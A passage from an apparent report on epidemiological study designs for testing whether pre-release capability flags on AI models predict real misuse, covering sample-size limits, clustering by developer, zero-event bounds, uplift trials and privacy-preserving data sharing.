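Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons in medicine often mix the effect of a new policy with the effects of other changes happening at the same time. In AI, new models appear every few weeks. Opus 5 arrived in July, between the two changes to Fable's safeguards, and gave attackers another option. For medical prediction models, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly selects which caregivers can use the model.

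A developer could do something similar when it introduces a new safeguard by switching it on for randomly chosen groups of accounts a few weeks before the rest. It would have to count attempts and misuse across all its models, because an attacker who encounters the new safeguard may open another account or move to a weaker model. It would also have to accept the risk of leaving some accounts without the safeguard for those weeks, so this approach suits fraud much better than biological weapons.

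## What so few models can show, and other designs

Even if researchers could account for the effect of safeguards, they would have very few models to study. A model version is useful only if its developer flagged or scored it before release and somebody can trace whether people misused it. None of the misused versions named in the public reports discussed earlier clearly qualifies. The malware that APT28 used against Ukraine requested a specific Qwen model, but that model probably has no published capability results. Anthropic named Opus 5, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 in its biology cases without establishing that the users intended harm. Including cases where intent is not established would add those three models, all from one developer.

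If developers disclosed the versions involved in their other cases, the number of versions with a flag status would limit the study's size. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have stated a flag status in biology for their flagship models. If each company has separately assessed five to ten versions since the start of 2025, there are 20 to 40 such versions. The earlier worked example, with 20 misused versions and 40 controls, would need more than that unless some versions served as controls more than once.

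### Precision with 10, 20 and 50 cases

The next table keeps the proportions of that example, with 90% of misused versions flagged and two controls per case. The odds ratio is 6 if 60% of the controls are flagged and 3 if 75% are.

| Misused versions | 95% interval if the odds ratio is 6 | 95% interval if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 to 57 | 0.3 to 30 |
| 20 | 1.2 to 30 | 0.6 to 15 |
| 50 | 2.2 to 16 | 1.1 to 8.4 |

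With 10 cases, even an odds ratio of 6 could be due to chance. Estimating it to within a factor of two would take about 106 misused versions. Adding controls would hardly help, because even with 20 cases and unlimited controls, the confidence interval around that odds ratio would run from 1.4 to 26.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, which had only two versions in the worked example. *The odds ratio*, a note on medical statistics, gives an example with about 15,000 people in which the smallest cell, with 141 people, accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

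A common rule of thumb also allows only one explanatory variable per ten cases. With 20 cases, researchers could study the flag and adjust for usage volume, but not also for safeguards and open weights.

### Versions from the same developer

These intervals are too narrow because versions from one developer are not independent. They tend to share training methods, tests, safeguards and account checks, and the same investigators look for misuse of all of them. A tenth version from one company therefore adds much less information than a first version from another.

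Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of units in each cluster and *ρ* is how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than units from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample.

Suppose the 60 versions in the worked example came from six developers, ten from each, and each developer flagged nearly all of its versions or almost none. The formula then shows roughly how much this clustering weakens the study.

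| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective number of versions | 95% interval for an odds ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 1.2 to 30 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 51 | 1.1 to 34 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 16 | 0.3 to 130 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.04 to 920 |

Nobody has measured *ρ* for the misuse of AI models, but medical data give some indication of its size. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, measured it for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 practices. The median was about 0.02, and most illnesses hardly depended on the practice. The highest value, 0.29, was for whether patients had had a kidney test on time, which depends largely on how the practice works. Documented misuse is probably more like the kidney test, because it depends partly on how hard the developer looks for it.

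Comparing versions from the same developer would remove differences between developers, but a developer that flags all its versions contributes nothing. The usual corrections for clustering also become unreliable with as few as six clusters.

### When there are no cases

The public reports describe no completed biological attack that used AI. A case-control study of that outcome isn't possible because there are no cases to compare with controls.

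Even if nobody has seen an outcome, researchers can calculate how common it could be. If each of *n* independent units has a probability *p* of the outcome, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who report no complications use this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

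If 40 flagged versions have gone without a biological attack, the upper limit is 3/40, so the record is still compatible with attackers using 7.5% of such versions. The calculation by year is even less reassuring, because only four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared. The 3/n shortcut fails for so few units, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% a year.

Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. Righetti put the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic at 0.15% without the AI capabilities in question and 1.0% with them. Four years without such an epidemic would be more than 99% likely at the first rate and 96% likely at the second, so they would barely help to show which rate is right. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance would take about 300 years without such an epidemic, so a few years without one can't show that a model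 is safe, and neither can a low capability score.

The rule also assumes that investigators would have recognised every AI-assisted attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a population mean much more than no reports from 10%. If investigators would recognise only a share *d* of AI-assisted attacks, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). With 40 versions and a recognition rate of 30%, the limit is 25%.

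But the upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when they feed into later decisions. For example, putting 53% a year into Righetti's model would imply roughly 740,000 expected deaths a year, and the less data we had, the higher that number would be. Instead, one can start from an explicit prior estimate and update it. If the prior carries as much weight as one epidemic in 100 years of observation, four years without an epidemic lower the estimate from 1% to 0.96% a year.

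### Designs with more data

Four other designs answer related questions and mostly avoid the shortage of models.

| Design | Data needed | Who holds them | Bias removed | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested case-control study | Banned and ordinary accounts, with the versions they used | One developer | Differences between companies | Closer monitoring of some versions |
| Case-crossover study | Each attacker's activity before and after a model change | Developers, sometimes police | Lasting differences between attackers | Trends over time, and bans that cut records short |
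| Prospective register | Scores fixed at release, then use and misuse | Developers, outside testers and investigators | Hindsight in scoring and in choosing models | Effects of safeguards, and uneven detection |
| Randomised uplift trial | Volunteers' results with and without AI | The researchers | Differences between people who do and don't use AI | Volunteers and tasks unlike real attackers and attacks |

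### Accounts inside one company

In a nested case-control study, researchers draw cases and controls from a complete list, here all of one developer's accounts. Cases would be accounts whose users had deliberately caused harm or prepared to, and controls would be other accounts active on the same dates. The exposure would be the capability score of the model version each account mainly used. The developer could also calculate absolute risks, because it knows how many accounts it has.

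Anthropic could try this with its 832 banned accounts, after removing any that don't meet the definition of misuse. If all of them qualify, and 60% mainly used a high-scoring version compared with 50% of 3,328 controls, the odds ratio would be 1.5, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.7. That estimate is far more precise than any study of whole versions could produce.

That precision is overstated, because all these accounts might have used only ten versions. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that with 1,000 observations per cluster, a *ρ* of only 0.01 makes the true standard error 3.3 times as large as one that ignores clustering. With about 416 accounts per version, as there would be here, the interval widens to 1.1–2.1 if *ρ* is 0.01 and to 0.7–3.1 if it is 0.05. The study could support firm conclusions about the versions it covers, but not about capability scores in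 general.

The developer may also have missed misuse on the versions it monitors less closely. Reviewers could check the controls for it, but they would probably find none. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 3,328 accounts is still compatible with a rate of 900 misused accounts per million. For a company with ten million users, that would be 9,000 accounts, over ten times as many as Anthropic described.

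### The same attacker before and after

Skilled attackers may prefer capable models and also do more harm whichever model they use. A case-crossover study avoids this problem by comparing each attacker with themselves at different times. For each misuse event, researchers check which model version the attacker was using just before it and which they used during an earlier period without misuse. If high capability encourages misuse, attackers should be using the more capable version more often just before misuse than in the earlier period.

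As in a matched-pair study, only attackers who used different kinds of version in the two periods provide information. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* gives a hypothetical example with 80 pairs, an odds ratio of 2.0 and a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.7. The standard error implies that only about 45 of the pairs were informative. A developer with several hundred well-documented accounts might find that many informative attackers.

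The main danger is that almost everyone moves to newer versions over time. If ordinary users were also twice as likely to have switched to the more capable version as away from it, routine upgrades could explain the whole odds ratio of 2.0. Researchers should therefore calculate the same ratio for ordinary accounts and divide the original odds ratio by it, which gives 1.0 in this example.

Attackers also choose when to switch models, perhaps because they are already planning something. A switch is more informative when the developer forces it, as when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 and the influenza researcher had to move to another model. Parikh and colleagues recommend using changes in versions and policies as natural experiments when studying AI's effects on health. The design works best for sudden events, but a fraud or hacking campaign may develop over months. It also loses track of attackers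 who open a new account after a ban, unless investigators can link the two accounts.

### A register of new models

A prospective register would record each version's scores, flag and safeguards on the day of release, then track its use and misuse for a fixed period. Nobody could change the scores after an attack or leave out models that spoiled the result. A developer that didn't want to publish a score could leave it with a third party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint that would later prove the score was unchanged.

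Drug regulators already require planned follow-up of this kind. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller that aimed to include 1,250 patients, partly because the researchers could reach that number within two years. If none of those patients had developed liver problems, the true rate would probably have been below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected some liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups. A register of AI models would need to include unflagged versions for the same reason.

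The register would also accumulate cases slowly. If developers assigned a flag status to 40 new versions a year and people seriously misused 10% of them, it would gain four cases a year. It would take five years to reach 20 cases and more than 26 to reach 106, by which time the original tests would be obsolete. Counting misuse events per unit of use would provide evidence faster, although clustering would still limit what could be concluded about flags.

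Developers would also have to report misuse to the register in a standard way, because voluntary reports are not enough. In drug safety, regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The new reporting laws won't solve this problem, because they cover few developers and mostly extreme events.

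### Trials of whether AI helps people

Randomised uplift trials don't need any real misuse, which makes them one of the few ways to study biological risk directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and leading models without safety classifiers, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

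Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, so the trial was too small for such a low actual rate. At that rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result rules out very large effects on completing the core tasks but not moderate ones. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.7 to 2.6).

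The result also depended on the models of the time. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The participants with workable plans may have been more able in other ways, so the 41% doesn't show what everybody could have achieved with better advice.

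Results from other trials vary by task. The fourfold gain in accuracy on biosecurity questions mentioned earlier comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study done entirely on computers. It was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, in which AI had mostly insignificant effects on completing a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

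New models come out faster than trials can test them. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial, which one of its researchers helped run, cost $1.9 million and that four leading models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running about two large trials a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are reliable. This would suit models that a developer can withdraw or protect better afterwards, but not open-weight models. METR also warns that trials may underestimate what determined attackers could do, because many volunteers are slow to learn how to use AI well.

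No trial can show whether anyone will attempt an attack. The laboratory trial also can't provide a score for each model version, because participants could switch freely between models from three companies. But it can estimate the share of people whom AI enables to do the work, which is one of the inputs to a risk model like Righetti's. Misuse records can't provide that share as long as there are no attacks.

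### Sharing data without sharing conversations

Two of these designs depend on logs of private conversations, which developers can't simply give to researchers. Instead, each company could run the same analysis code for the researchers and send back only an odds ratio and its standard error. Suppose one company reports an odds ratio of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and another reports 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Neither result is statistically significant alone. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined odds ratio of 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 2.8. Each odds ratio comes from a comparison within one company, so differences in how the companies detect misuse can't create the association.

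Companies could also share the four counts in the table after adding a little random noise, so that nobody can tell whether a particular account is included. Differential privacy, a formal version of this, works well for thousands of accounts but badly for 20 misused versions. In the worked example, changing the number of unflagged cases from two to one would raise the odds ratio from 6 to 12, and changing it to three would lower the ratio to 4.

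Developers could track attackers who use several companies' models by comparing encrypted lists of banned users' identifiers with a method called private set intersection. Each company would learn only which entries appear on both lists. The overlap would help link accounts and estimate how much misuse both companies had missed, but it would not include attackers who use different identities at each company.

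Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. To support a study of flags, each entry would need the exact model version, date, harm area and severity, but no conversations. The database would also need each version's usage volume, which is commercially sensitive, so companies may guard it more closely than their misuse records. An independent body could hold those figures and use them to select the controls without publishing them. It should also inspect a random sample of the underlying cases at each company, since a developer can influence the result by deciding which accounts count as misuse, without changing any of the statistics.
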